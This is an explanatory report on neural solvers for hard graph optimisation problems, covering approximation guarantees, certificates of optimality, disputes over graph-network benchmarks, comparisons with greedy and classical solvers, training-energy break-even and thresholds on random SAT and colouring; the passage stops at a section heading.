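# Neural solvers for hard graph optimisation problems: why they degrade, why they lack worst-case guarantees, and what hybrid designs restore

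## What is a neural solver, and what would a guarantee be?

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. Road networks, circuit layouts and clashes in an exam timetable can all be represented as graphs. The goal of a graph optimisation problem is to find the best choice of vertices or edges under some rule, such as the shortest route or the largest group of exams without a clash. For decades, people have tackled these problems with classical solvers, which are hand-written algorithms with no trained component. Since about 2015, researchers have also trained neural networks to solve them. A neural solver is a trained network that outputs a solution or the decisions that build one.

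### The problems and why they are hard

An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which share an edge, and the maximum independent set problem is to find the largest one. If vertices are exams and edges link exams with a student in common, an independent set is a group of exams that can run at the same time. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one endpoint of every edge, and the minimum vertex cover problem is to find the smallest one. A set of vertices is independent exactly when the remaining vertices form a vertex cover, so solving one problem also solves the other.

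Maximum cut is the problem of splitting the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Colouring is the problem of using as few colours as possible while giving the two ends of every edge different colours. The travelling salesman problem (TSP) is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, given the distance between every pair. Satisfiability is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause, such as "x or not-y or z", is true. We can turn it into a graph problem by drawing a vertex for each term of each clause, joining the terms within a clause to one another, and joining every x to every not-x. The clauses can all be true together exactly when this graph has an independent set with as many vertices as there are clauses.

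All six problems are NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which was still unsolved when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* appeared in late November 2026. Most theorists expect the answer to be no, written P ≠ NP. If they are right, no algorithm can find optimal solutions to an NP-hard problem in polynomial time for every instance (Williamson and Shmoys, *An Introduction to Approximation Algorithms*, 2011). A solver must therefore give up at least one of optimality, polynomial running time and coverage of every instance.

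NP-hardness describes a problem's worst instances. Many graphs are easy, including trees and, for many problems, graphs of small treewidth, a measure of how close a graph is to a tree. NP-hardness also does not mean that an exact answer must take exponential time. Researchers long assumed something close to this for satisfiability, called the exponential time hypothesis, but an OpenAI system disproved it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Yang Liang (2026), writing for DoNews, added that practical algorithms would need much further work.

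### Exact algorithms, approximation algorithms and heuristics

An exact algorithm returns an optimal solution on every instance and proves that it is optimal, but there is no useful limit on its running time. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for machine-learning solvers, classes the commercial packages Gurobi and CPLEX as exact.

An approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time but accepts a bounded loss of solution quality. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes define an α-approximation algorithm as a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a solution with a value of at most α times the optimum for minimisation problems, or at least α times the optimum for maximisation problems. (Some authors quote the inverse for maximisation, so a ratio of 0.5 and a factor of 2 mean the same thing.) The difficulty, according to slides from Temple University, is proving that a value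 is close to the optimum without knowing the optimum.

A simple algorithm for vertex cover shows how a worst-case guarantee is possible. It goes through the edges one at a time and, whenever neither endpoint of an edge is in the cover yet, adds both. The edges whose endpoints it adds form a matching, meaning that no two share an endpoint. Even the smallest cover therefore needs at least one vertex for each of these edges. The algorithm uses two, so its cover is at most twice the size of the smallest on every graph.

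For maximum cut, the best known guarantee is about 0.878, as Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2022) note in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*. Goemans and Williamson's algorithm achieves it by solving a continuous version of the problem (a semidefinite program) and rounding the result at random. By comparison, assigning each vertex to a side by coin toss cuts half the edges on average. Both constants, 2 and 0.878, are the best that polynomial-time algorithms can achieve if P ≠ NP. This follows from the unique games conjecture, which an OpenAI model proved in work released in October 2026. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that improving even slightly on semidefinite programming is NP-hard for a whole range of problems.

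Independent set is much harder to approximate than vertex cover. On graphs with n vertices, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the optimum for any ε above zero, a result that Semidoc's *Greedy algorithm for maximum independent set* attributes to Johan Håstad. Returning any single vertex already comes within a factor of n, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better on general graphs unless P = NP. The factor-of-2 guarantee for vertex cover does not carry over to independent set. If the smallest cover contains half the vertices, a cover twice that size contains all of them, and the independent set outside it is empty.

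A heuristic comes with no bound on solution quality, though it may do very well in practice. People usually compare neural solvers with the heuristics KaMIS, for independent sets, and LKH-3, for the TSP. The simplest heuristic for independent sets is degree greedy, which repeatedly adds a vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours to the set, then deletes it and those neighbours from the graph, until no vertices are left. This is sensible because a vertex with few neighbours rules out few other candidates.

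Degree greedy can still go wrong on a graph of eight vertices. Vertex v has edges to a, b and c. Each of a, b and c also has edges to all four members of a clique, a group in which every pair shares an edge. Vertex v has degree 3, a, b and c have degree 5, and the clique members have degree 6. Degree greedy takes v first because it has the lowest degree, then deletes a, b and c. Only the clique remains, and it can supply just one vertex, so greedy ends with an independent set of 2 even though {a, b, c} is an independent set of 3.

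The gap between greedy and the optimum can grow with the graph. Semidoc generalises the example by replacing a, b and c with k vertices and using a clique of size k. Greedy still ends with 2 vertices, while the optimum is k. Degree greedy does have guarantees on restricted classes of graph. If no vertex has more than Δ neighbours, it comes within a factor of (Δ+2)/3 of the optimum. On trees it is optimal, because it always picks a leaf or an isolated vertex, and some largest independent set always contains that vertex. The same rule can thus be a heuristic on general graphs and an approximation algorithm on sparse ones. Deciding in advance whether degree greedy will output an optimal set is also hard. Mari, in *Study of greedy algorithm for solving Maximum Independent Set problem*, cites a proof of this by Bodlaender and colleagues and extends it to bipartite graphs and to planar graphs in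 which every vertex has three neighbours.

### Gaps and certificates

Experiments need a number for how far a solution falls short, and the usual one is the gap. Feng and colleagues define it as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|\text{cost} - c^*|}{\max(|\text{cost}|,\, |c^*|)}$$

where c* is the optimal or best-known cost of the instance, and they assign a gap of 1 to any invalid solution. On the eight-vertex graph degree greedy has a gap of 1/3. Scored as a vertex cover, the very same answer uses 6 vertices where 5 would do, and its gap is 1/6. Gaps for different problems are not comparable, then, even when the solutions are identical.

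A gap against the best-known value compares a solver fairly with earlier searches, but it doesn't limit how much better a solution could exist. Suppose a solver finds an independent set of 95 vertices on a graph where the record is 100. Its gap is 5%, but if the true optimum is 125, which nobody has found, the solver is really 24% short. This situation is ordinary, since many instances in the hard half of FrontierCO have no known optimum. The formula even gives a positive gap to a solver that beats the record, unless someone updates c* first.

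A certificate limits how far a solution can fall short of the optimum. To certify that {a, b, c} is optimal, we can divide the eight vertices into three groups: v with a, b with the whole clique, and c alone. Every two vertices in the same group share an edge, so an independent set can contain at most one vertex from each group, and therefore at most three in total. Anyone can check this without trusting the program that found the set. Dividing the eight vertices into four joined pairs gives a weaker certificate. It proves only that no independent set has more than four vertices, so it does not rule out a 25% shortfall for {a, b, c}, even though that set is optimal.

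Proving that a solution is optimal can take far more computation than finding it. The largest road-map TSP solved to proven optimality is a walking tour of 81,998 bars, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. The university's *korea81998 Computation* records that Keld Helsgaun, who wrote LKH, had a tour within an hour of receiving the data in December 2024, and one 0.09% shorter a day later. The second tour was optimal, but proving this took until the following year and used about 44 years of processor time spread over many machines. The proof came from Concorde, a program that uses linear programming. It first lets a tour use fractions of a road, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound, since the optimum of this easier problem cannot be longer than the shortest real tour. Concorde then raises the bound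 by adding constraints that every real tour satisfies. When this stalls, it splits the problem into tours that use a certain road and tours that do not, and bounds each half. The search needed 2,121 subproblems.

Stopping a solver early still leaves a useful bound. In *1,331,906,450 Stars*, Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun certify that a tour of 1.33 billion stars is at most 1.0038 times as long as the shortest possible tour, whose length is unknown. They suspect that the tour is much closer to optimal than this and attribute the difference to a loose lower bound, as with the four pairs above.

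### How a network produces a solution

Most early work was on the TSP. Schuetz and colleagues trace it to the pointer network of Vinyals and colleagues (2015), which learned from solved examples to output the cities in the order to visit them. Bello and colleagues (2016) trained a similar network without solved examples, using reinforcement learning with tour length as the signal. Khalil and colleagues (2017) learned greedy rules for vertex cover, maximum cut and the TSP on graphs of up to about 1,200 vertices. Kool and colleagues (2018) used an attention network to find near-optimal tours of up to 100 cities.

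Labels such as "diffusion solver" or "reinforcement-learning solver" mix up separate design choices. *ML4CO-Bench-101* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) separates three: how the solver produces a solution, which network it uses, and how that network learns. The first matters most for whether the solution is valid. Some solvers predict the whole solution at once, and others build it piece by piece.

One-shot prediction usually rests on a graph neural network, which works by message passing. Each vertex starts with a vector of numbers. In each layer it averages its neighbours' vectors and combines the average with its own. In the version that Schuetz and colleagues use,

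$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\Big(W_k \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{h_u^{k-1}}{|N(v)|} + B_k\, h_v^{k-1}\Big)$$

where h_v^k is the vector of vertex v after layer k, N(v) is the set of its neighbours, W_k and B_k are matrices that training adjusts and all vertices share, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After k layers a vertex's vector depends only on the part of the graph within k steps of it. The final layer gives each vertex a number p between 0 and 1, roughly the network's confidence that the vertex belongs in the solution.

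Supervised training fits these numbers to solutions that another solver has found. This requires many solved hard instances, but the difficulty of solving them is the reason for building the neural solver. Ties between solutions also cause trouble. For example, a ring of six vertices has two largest independent sets, each made of alternate vertices. If the training data contain both equally often, the best fit is p = 0.5 at every vertex, which favours neither set. *COExpander* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem at scale, where overly smooth maps of probabilities hinder the step that turns them into a solution.

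Schuetz and colleagues need no solved examples. They train on the objective itself, with a penalty for breaking the rules. For independent set the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i} p_i + P \sum_{(i,j) \in E} p_i\, p_j$$

The first term rewards choosing vertices, and the second, summed over the edges E, penalises choosing both ends of an edge; they set P = 2. Training starts again from random vectors for each graph, so the training itself searches for that graph's solution. Afterwards they round every p to 0 or 1 and, if both ends of an edge are still chosen, remove one of them.

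On the eight-vertex graph, the set {a, b, c} has a loss of −3 and greedy's answer, v plus one clique member, has a loss of −2, so the better set has the lower loss. But greedy's answer is a local minimum. Raising p for vertex a by a small amount t subtracts t from the loss and adds 4t, because a has edges to both chosen vertices. Raising p for another clique member by t subtracts t and adds 2t. Gradient descent on the probabilities therefore cannot leave that point. Schuetz and colleagues rerun the training, up to five times per graph, when a result looks obviously poor.

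Diffusion models also return a complete solution, but over several rounds. They start from random values on the vertices or edges, and the network repeatedly removes some of the noise until a plausible solution remains. *Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025), which compares solvers for independent set, describes two diffusion models: DIFUSCO, which learns from solved instances, and DiffUCO, which trains without solutions.

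A solver can instead build the answer step by step. An attention model for the TSP turns each city into a vector. At every step it scores the unvisited cities against the tour so far, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a city and excludes it from later steps. The result is always a valid tour. However, the network has to run once per city, so Feng and colleagues point out that a TSP with 10 million cities requires 10 million runs.

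Reinforcement learning is a common way to train such step-by-step policies. The policy builds many solutions, and training makes the choices that led to better-than-expected results more likely. LwD, a policy for independent sets, adds several vertices in each step. A GFlowNet is instead trained to make the probability of ending at a given solution proportional to that solution's reward, so that repeated runs give varied good answers and one can keep the best. The GFlowNet solver LTFT adds one vertex at a time, a procedure that Wu and colleagues describe as very similar to degree greedy. Both policies are non-backtracking, meaning that a chosen vertex stays chosen. On the eight-vertex graph, any such policy that starts with v cannot reach an optimal solution, however good its later choices.

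In all these designs, a rule that a person wrote, such as blocking visited cities or deleting one end of a bad edge, makes the answer valid. No such rule ensures that the answer is good. Training lowers an average over the training graphs, or the loss on a single graph, and a solver with a low average can still give a terrible answer on some graph outside the sample. A neural solver is therefore a heuristic in the sense above, unless someone adds a proof. The proof could be an approximation ratio, established in advance for every graph, or a certificate for one particular answer. A certificate is easier to add from outside, because a bound holds no matter which program found the solution. For example, Concorde provided the proof for the Korean tour, which a heuristic had supplied, and used the tour's length to discard subproblems and rule out roads that no better tour could use.

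## How do neural solvers compare with classical ones?

How well neural solvers compare depends heavily on which classical solver they are tested against. In 2022 Schuetz and colleagues claimed that their graph network "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers" and can handle millions of variables. Within months, physicists published two comments showing that greedy algorithms did better.

### The dispute over the physics-inspired network

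Most of the evidence came from random regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same number of neighbours, d, and the edges are otherwise random. Schuetz and colleagues used d = 3 and d = 5 and graphs of up to a million vertices. They compared the network with two approximation algorithms, Goemans and Williamson's for maximum cut and Boppana and Halldórsson's for independent set. The network did about as well as both, but these algorithms are so slow that they could be run only on graphs of up to a few hundred vertices. On larger graphs, they compared the network with theoretical upper bounds. For d = 5, its independent sets contained 33.8% of the vertices, and the bound was 38.4%. Such a comparison doesn't show whether a much simpler algorithm would have done as well.

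Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, ran degree greedy on the same kind of graph. At d = 5, it found independent sets 6% larger than the network's. On a million vertices, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, running on a laptop. Simulated annealing, a random search that accepts worse solutions less often over time, came within 1% of the size that physicists calculate to be optimal. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that such sparse graphs are probably easy and proposed random regular graphs with d above 16 as a harder test.

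*Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (Boettcher, 2022) made a similar case for maximum cut and showed how the choice of scale had hidden the network's shortfall. A graph with n vertices, each of degree 3, has 1.5n edges, and assigning each vertex to a side by coin toss cuts about 0.75n of them. The network cut about 1.28n. Boettcher measured only the gain over the coin toss, and on that scale the network fell more than 15% short of the estimated optimum. As a share of the whole cut, the same shortfall is less than half as large, because the whole cut includes the 0.75n that coin tosses would achieve.

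Boettcher also ran a simple algorithm that picks vertices at random and moves each one to the other side of the partition if that cuts more edges. It did almost as well as the network. Letting it continue for another 5n moves, some of which temporarily made the cut smaller, reduced its shortfall to about 6%.

In their *Reply to* Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that the criticism was aimed at a deliberately basic network. When they switched to GraphSAGE layers and raised the penalty P from 2 to 10, the network matched degree greedy at d = 3 and remained slightly behind at d = 5. For maximum cut, their *Reply to* Boettcher (2023) reports an improvement from 1.28n to 1.337n, still about 2% behind Boettcher's longer search on the scale Boettcher proposed.

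The authors also argued that their network's training time grows as n^0.8, while degree greedy's running time grows as n^1.15. But the network was not faster at any size they tested, and its training time cannot keep growing more slowly than n indefinitely, since just reading a graph takes time proportional to its size.

Schuetz and colleagues also argued more broadly that sparse regular graphs are the wrong test. Greedy algorithms do well on them, but many real networks have hubs, vertices with far more neighbours than average. They cited their own work on graph colouring, where they had found that a neural network could outperform greedy algorithms, particularly on dense graphs. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had anticipated an argument about density. They cited the planted clique problem, where a neural network did worse than classical methods at finding a large clique hidden in a dense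 random graph. Schuetz and colleagues replied that this network, too, was a basic one.

The colouring result is a good reason not to use greedy algorithms as the standard baseline for every problem. But it does not justify the original claim, because Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi regard beating greedy algorithms as the minimum requirement for a new solver. In their reply, Schuetz and colleagues said they had not claimed to outperform all heuristics.

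The original paper had also tested the network on seven standard maximum-cut graphs, where it missed the best known cut by 0.8% to 1.4% of the edges. Even a gap this small can be a poor result. On one of the graphs, G49, the network missed 82 of the 6,000 edges, while all four of the other solvers in the comparison cut every edge. Whenever it is possible to cut every edge, it is easy to do so by putting any vertex on one side, its neighbours on the other, their neighbours back on the first side, and so on.

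### Independent sets on familiar graphs

The physics-inspired network is not trained on other graphs, so the dispute did not settle whether training on thousands of similar graphs would help. Wu and colleagues tested this for independent set. For each type of graph, they trained four solvers on 4,000 examples and tested them on new graphs of the same type, where trained solvers should do best. Training could take up to 96 hours on an A100 data-centre GPU, and DiffUCO used four of these GPUs.

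The main classical solver in the comparison was ReduMIS, the stronger of the two programs in KaMIS. It ran on one processor thread, with a limit of 24 hours per graph, but never needed more than 75 minutes on graphs of up to 3,000 vertices. The learned solvers and degree greedy each made 20 attempts per graph and kept the best result. The table shows the average number of vertices in the independent sets they found.

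| Test graphs | Degree greedy | ReduMIS | LwD | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100 vertices, average degree 10 | 29.25 | 30.50 | 30.38 | 28.62 | 30.25 | 30.02 |
| Random, 3,000 vertices, average degree 10 | 907.13 | 954.25 | 934.12 | 888.25 | 902.00 | 935.28† |
| Random, 3,000 vertices, average degree 100 | 183.63 | 201.50 | 190.75* | 184.00 | 171.38 | 194.07† |
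| With hubs, 300 vertices, m = 50 | 38.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 41.75 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| With hubs, 3,000 vertices, m = 15 | 709.50 | 754.50 | 727.75* | 661.88 | 726.38 | 737.38† |
| RB, 800 to 1,200 vertices | 39.16 | 42.95 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 36.22 | 38.91 |
| Reddit discussions, about 500 vertices | 350.73 | 350.66 | 350.73 | 343.35 | 350.72 | 350.69 |

\* Training ran out of time. † Training used graphs of 1,000 vertices.

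On small random graphs, LwD comes within half a percent of ReduMIS. On graphs with 3,000 vertices and an average degree of 100, LwD finds independent sets 5% smaller than those from ReduMIS, and DIFUSCO's are 15% smaller. LwD and DiffUCO might both have done better on these larger graphs with complete training on graphs of that size, but this does not explain the results of LTFT and DIFUSCO. LTFT beats degree greedy by about a third of a vertex on average, and on most graphs this dense it usually picks a vertex of smallest degree, as degree greedy does. DIFUSCO does worse than degree greedy, even though it was trained on solutions from ReduMIS.

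The graphs with hubs test the argument that regular graphs favour greedy algorithms. A program builds each graph from m starting vertices, attaching every new vertex to m existing ones and preferring those that already have many neighbours. With 300 vertices and m = 50, degree greedy finds an independent set of only 38 vertices, while ReduMIS and three of the learned solvers find one of 50. These are presumably the 50 starting vertices, which have no edges to one another but later gain so many neighbours that greedy avoids them. The learned solvers have clearly learned something that the greedy rule misses. They do no better than ReduMIS, however, and they fall behind it again on the larger graphs with hubs.

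The learned solvers do worst on the RB graphs, which come from a random constraint problem and are meant to be hard. All four do worse than degree greedy, and LwD's sets are 17% smaller than greedy's.

The Reddit graphs are so sparse that nearly every method, including degree greedy, finds about 350.7 vertices. The methods also nearly tie on a collection of small, dense graphs of scientific collaborations, where DIFUSCO beats ReduMIS by an average of 0.05 vertices. Results on such graphs do not distinguish a good solver from a simple one. Wu and colleagues wanted harder real-world graphs, but they needed more than 4,000 similar graphs for training and testing and found only these two suitable collections. A harder set used in earlier research has only 37 graphs.

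iSCO runs on the same GPU as the learned solvers but needs no training, because it searches by random sampling combined with simulated annealing. On random graphs with 3,000 vertices and average degree 100, it finds 200.38 vertices on average, within 1% of ReduMIS, so running on a GPU does not explain the learned solvers' weaker results. Graph size is a more serious obstacle for them. None could complete training on graphs of more than 3,000 vertices within the time and memory limits, whereas ReduMIS also solved sparse graphs with a million vertices.

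Developers often improve a network's answer with local search, which can hide how much the network contributed. Wu and colleagues added a simple version that swaps one vertex in the set for two others whenever possible. On random graphs with 3,000 vertices and average degree 30, this raised DIFUSCO's average set size from 413.38 to 442.75. Degree greedy reached 451.88 without local search, and ReduMIS reached 493.13.

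Ma and colleagues designed ML4CO-Bench-101 to measure what the network itself contributes. The benchmark covers seven problems and 65 datasets. It combines the shared features of published methods into a standard one-shot solver, a standard step-by-step solver and a third that expands a partial solution by a variable number of decisions at a time. Ma and colleagues argue that heuristics before or after the network should not make up for weak predictions. This is the right standard for judging what a network has learned, but people who just need a good solution care about the whole program. A comparison of whole programs should give the classical solver the same local search as the neural one.

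### Larger and less familiar instances

Wu and colleagues mostly tested random graphs of moderate size. FrontierCO, Feng and colleagues' benchmark, instead draws on industrial problems and on instances that optimisation researchers still find difficult. It covers eight problems, each with an easy and a hard set of instances. Feng and colleagues used it to test 16 learned solvers, including language-model agents that write programs. The largest instances are a travelling salesman problem with 10 million cities and an independent-set problem with 8 million vertices.

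The benchmark gives every solver a one-hour limit and the same computing resources. In slides on the benchmark, Feng and colleagues explain that developers often tune a new method heavily and put less work into the baselines. A reported improvement may then be due more to the extra tuning than to a better algorithm.

Good results on a standard test can be misleading. LEHD, an attention network that builds routes one stop at a time, has a gap of 0.72% on a standard test. Its gap is about 14 times as large (10%) on FrontierCO's easy set, and it reaches 77% on the hard set.

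Missing answers are a more likely explanation than bad routes for much of LEHD's 77% average gap on the hard instances. The benchmark counts a missing or invalid answer as a gap of 100%. Under its formula, a valid route with a gap of 77% would be more than four times as long as the reference. If LEHD kept its 10% gap wherever it finished, it would have to fail on about three quarters of the hard instances to average 77%. A faster computer might fix the failures caused by missed deadlines, but it would not fix bad routes.

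Feng and colleagues find that the gap between learned and classical solvers generally widens as instances become larger or more structurally complex. They also find cases where learned solvers beat classical ones.

### When does training pay for itself?

These benchmarks mostly compare solution quality, but the usual argument for neural solvers is that someone who solves many similar instances could train a network once and then get each answer with little computation. *ML4CO* (2021), a paper on a competition to improve the exact solver SCIP with machine learning, gives the example of an energy network. Its operator solves almost the same problem every day, because the power grid stays fixed and only the demand changes. Airlines and delivery companies also face similar problems repeatedly. A network might learn regularities in these instances that would be hard to write down as rules. The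 argument does not apply to the physics-inspired network, which has to train again for every graph.

Training can take a lot of computing time, though. To create DIFUSCO's training data, Wu and colleagues ran ReduMIS on 4,000 graphs of each type, for up to an hour per graph. Anyone with fewer than 4,000 graphs to solve could have used that time to run ReduMIS, the better solver, on their own graphs.

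Afifi (2026), in *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, calculated how many instances it takes to recover the energy used in training. Suppose training uses an amount of energy D, and solving one instance then takes e_a with the network and e_h with the classical solver. The network breaks even after

$$N = \frac{D}{e_h - e_a}$$

instances. If it uses as much energy per instance as the classical solver, or more, it never breaks even. Both solvers must also be good enough. In the main comparison, Afifi required the average gap to be below 5%, and also the gap at the 95th percentile, so that a solver could not pass with good typical answers and a tail of bad ones.

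The comparison used vehicle routing, in which vans with limited capacity deliver to a set of customers and the aim is to minimise the total distance. The classical solver was hybrid genetic search, which combines good solutions into new ones and improves them by local search. Its time limit was ten seconds per instance. For 50 customers, training an attention network on a workstation took 4.62 million joules. The trained network then used 6.60 joules per instance, compared with 40.69 for genetic search, so the energy saved would equal the energy used in training after about 135,000 instances. Solving that many would take four and a half months at 1,000 a day, or about 370 years at one a day.

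The result depends on the set-up. For 100 customers at standard numerical precision, the network used more energy per instance than genetic search, so it would never have broken even. With less precise arithmetic, it broke even after about 1.05 million instances. On a more powerful machine, the break-even point for 50 customers fell to about 23,000 instances, but the energy measured for genetic search there included that of a GPU it was not using.

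As in the 2022 dispute, the choice of baseline matters most. Genetic search can meet the 5% standard in less than ten seconds. Afifi found that 10 iterations were enough for 50 customers and 30 for 100, using 0.184 and 1.025 joules per instance on the workstation. For 50 customers, this is about a thirty-sixth of the energy the attention network used. Every network that met the standard used more energy per instance than these short runs, so none could make up for the energy used in training, however many instances it solved. When Afifi relaxed the standard to 10%, one network for 100 customers qualified in a lower-energy mode and could save energy overall, but only after about 103 million instances.

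The study tested two closely related networks on small instances, and Afifi does not claim that the ranking holds for other problems. It also did not measure how long a user waits for a single answer, which may matter more to a dispatcher than energy does. Compared with the ten-second search, a trained network saves energy only after solving about 135,000 instances, and a company whose deliveries change enough to require retraining has to reach that number again with each new network.

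## Why do the hardest random instances defeat graph neural networks?

Random constraint problems, such as the one behind the RB graphs, are useful tests because the ratio of constraints to variables largely determines how hard a typical instance is. Physicists have worked out how the solutions change as this ratio rises, so researchers can see how far each solver gets before it fails.

### How the solutions disappear

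To make a random 4-SAT formula with N variables, a program writes M clauses. For each clause it picks four different variables at random and puts "not" in front of each with probability one half. Of the sixteen ways to set four variables, only one makes the clause false, so any given assignment makes it true with probability 15/16. The average number of solutions is therefore

$$2^N \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^M$$

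The average number of solutions drops below one when α = M/N, the number of clauses per variable, passes 10.74. Typical large formulas already have no solutions above α = 9.931, but a few formulas with a huge number of solutions raise the average.

As α rises, the arrangement of the solutions changes twice before they run out (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*). When α is low, most solutions form one connected mass, and a search can move between them by changing a few variables at a time. At α = 9.38, the mass breaks up into exponentially many clusters. Moving between clusters requires changing a fixed share of all the variables and passing through assignments that make some clauses false. At α = 9.547, most of the remaining solutions concentrate in far fewer clusters, a change called condensation.

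Clusters seem a natural reason for a search to fail, since it can settle on an assignment with very few false clauses and no solution nearby. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (Gamarnik, 2025) reports that the best known algorithms stop finding solutions at about the density where clusters appear, which strengthened this suspicion. With K variables per clause and K large, that density is about 2^K (ln K)/K clauses per variable, although formulas have solutions up to about 2^K ln 2.

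However, clusters do not prove that an instance is hard. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) makes the same point about solution spaces that are even more fragmented, noting that message-passing algorithms still find solutions efficiently in many such problems.

3-SAT is an easier test than 4-SAT, although both are NP-hard. In random 3-SAT, unlike 4-SAT, clustering and condensation of the solutions occur at the same ratio of clauses to variables, α = 3.86. Classical algorithms can solve typical 3-SAT formulas almost up to α = 4.267, where solutions vanish, but no known algorithm gets so close to the corresponding threshold for 4-SAT. Colouring random graphs follows the same pattern, with three colours easier than five. Skenderi and colleagues point out that most earlier work on neural solvers used only 3-SAT or 3-colouring.

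### A benchmark with adjustable difficulty

Skenderi and colleagues built a benchmark that includes the harder cases. For 4-SAT, they used 21 values of α from 8 to 10 and five sizes from 16 to 256 variables. They generated 800 training formulas and 200 test formulas for each combination, or 84,000 training formulas in all. The 3-SAT set is twice as large and covers α from 3 to 5. For colouring, they varied the average degree c in the same way. The benchmark also has instances with 512 to 16,384 variables, to test solvers on sizes absent from the training set. They report network scores for up to 1,024 variables, and also ran the two best classical solvers on the largest instances.

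Two of the neural solvers, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, pass messages between clauses and literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). NeuroSAT produces one assignment at the end. QuerySAT tries an assignment in every round and feeds the resulting loss and its gradient into the next round. Both learned by minimising a loss that reaches zero when every clause is true. Skenderi and colleagues also trained NeuroSAT on solutions from an exact solver, but this version did much worse, perhaps because a formula can have many solutions.

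For colouring, they used a recurrent version of the physics-inspired network, which feeds its previous output back into its input as it trains on each graph. They also ran QuerySAT on colouring problems rewritten as satisfiability problems.

The best classical solver was focused Metropolis search, a very simple algorithm. It picks a false clause at random, then one of the variables in that clause, and proposes flipping its value. It always accepts a flip that does not increase the number of false clauses, and it accepts a flip that adds ΔE false clauses with probability η^ΔE. For 4-SAT, η is 0.293, so the search accepts 29% of proposed flips that add one false clause and 9% of those that add two.

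Larger instances take more computation to solve, and the amount each solver is allowed can decide a comparison between them. NeuroSAT and QuerySAT apply the same layer repeatedly, so they can run for more iterations in testing than in training. When NeuroSAT was fixed at 32 iterations, its performance fell as formulas grew. Skenderi and colleagues therefore gave both networks 2N iterations and also let the classical solvers' budgets grow with N.

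On satisfiable 4-SAT formulas with up to 256 variables, NeuroSAT solved 47.5%, QuerySAT 66.6%, simulated annealing 82.6% and focused Metropolis search 95.2%. The differences were much smaller on 3-SAT, where NeuroSAT solved 84.5% and QuerySAT 92.4%. On 4-SAT formulas with 512 or 1,024 variables, NeuroSAT's score fell to 15.3% and QuerySAT's to 60.0%, while focused Metropolis search solved 98.6%.

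These scores are somewhat biased towards focused Metropolis search. A formula counted as satisfiable only if at least one solver found a solution, and extra-long runs of this search found most of the solutions, so satisfiable formulas that it cannot solve may be missing from the count. But simulated annealing has no such advantage, and it also beat both networks.

The networks were also slower on 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables. NeuroSAT took 25 seconds on average and QuerySAT 323, compared with 4 for focused Metropolis search on the same machine. When NeuroSAT failed on the smaller formulas, it left only 0.28% of the clauses false on average. That might be acceptable to a user who wants as many true clauses as possible, but not to one who needs all of them to be true.

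### Where each solver stops

A solver's score depends on which densities α the test includes. A better measure is the algorithmic threshold, the density above which the solver stops solving typical large instances. To estimate it, Skenderi and colleagues plot the share of instances solved against α, with one curve for each instance size N. Below the threshold, the solver is more likely to solve larger instances than smaller ones, and above it less likely, so the curves get steeper as N grows and cross at the threshold. If the curves keep moving left as N grows, without crossing, they give only an upper bound on the threshold.

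The first three rows of the table describe the problems, and the rest give the solvers' estimated thresholds. The SAT columns are in clauses per variable and the colouring columns in average degree.

| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT | 3-colouring | 5-colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions form clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 | 4 | 12.837 |
| Solutions condense | 3.86 | 9.547 | 4 | 13.23 |
| Solutions vanish | 4.267 | 9.931 | 4.687 | 13.669 |
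| Focused Metropolis search | 4.2 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Simulated annealing | 4.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| QuerySAT | 4.1 | 9.1 | at most 3.48 | at most 10 |
| NeuroSAT | 3.8 | at most 8.1 | – | – |
| Recurrent physics-inspired network | – | – | at most 4.0 | at most 11.4 |

In 4-SAT, focused Metropolis search keeps working well after the solutions have formed clusters, and even after they have condensed. Both networks fail on typical large formulas before the clusters form, for example at α = 9.2, where most solutions still belong to one connected mass. In 5-colouring, they also fail before clusters form. Skenderi and colleagues link the networks' decline on harder problems to these changes in the solutions, but their estimates suggest that something else causes the networks to fail first.

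NeuroSAT and QuerySAT may fail on the hardest random instances partly because they were trained on instances with at most 256 variables, while a threshold describes the behaviour of much larger ones. This explanation does not apply to the physics-inspired network, which trains on each graph it has to colour.

Even the best search slows down sharply as c rises. Skenderi and colleagues ran it without a time limit on 5-colouring graphs built to have at least one solution. They measured time in sweeps of N attempted changes, where N is the number of vertices. At c = 12.5, the number of sweeps needed levels off as the graph grows. At c = 13.0, it grows roughly in proportion to N. At c = 13.5, it grows like exp(0.931 N^0.415), so going from 1,000 to 2,000 vertices multiplies it by more than 200. The value of c at which a solver starts to fail therefore depends on how long it is allowed to run.

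### The overlap gap

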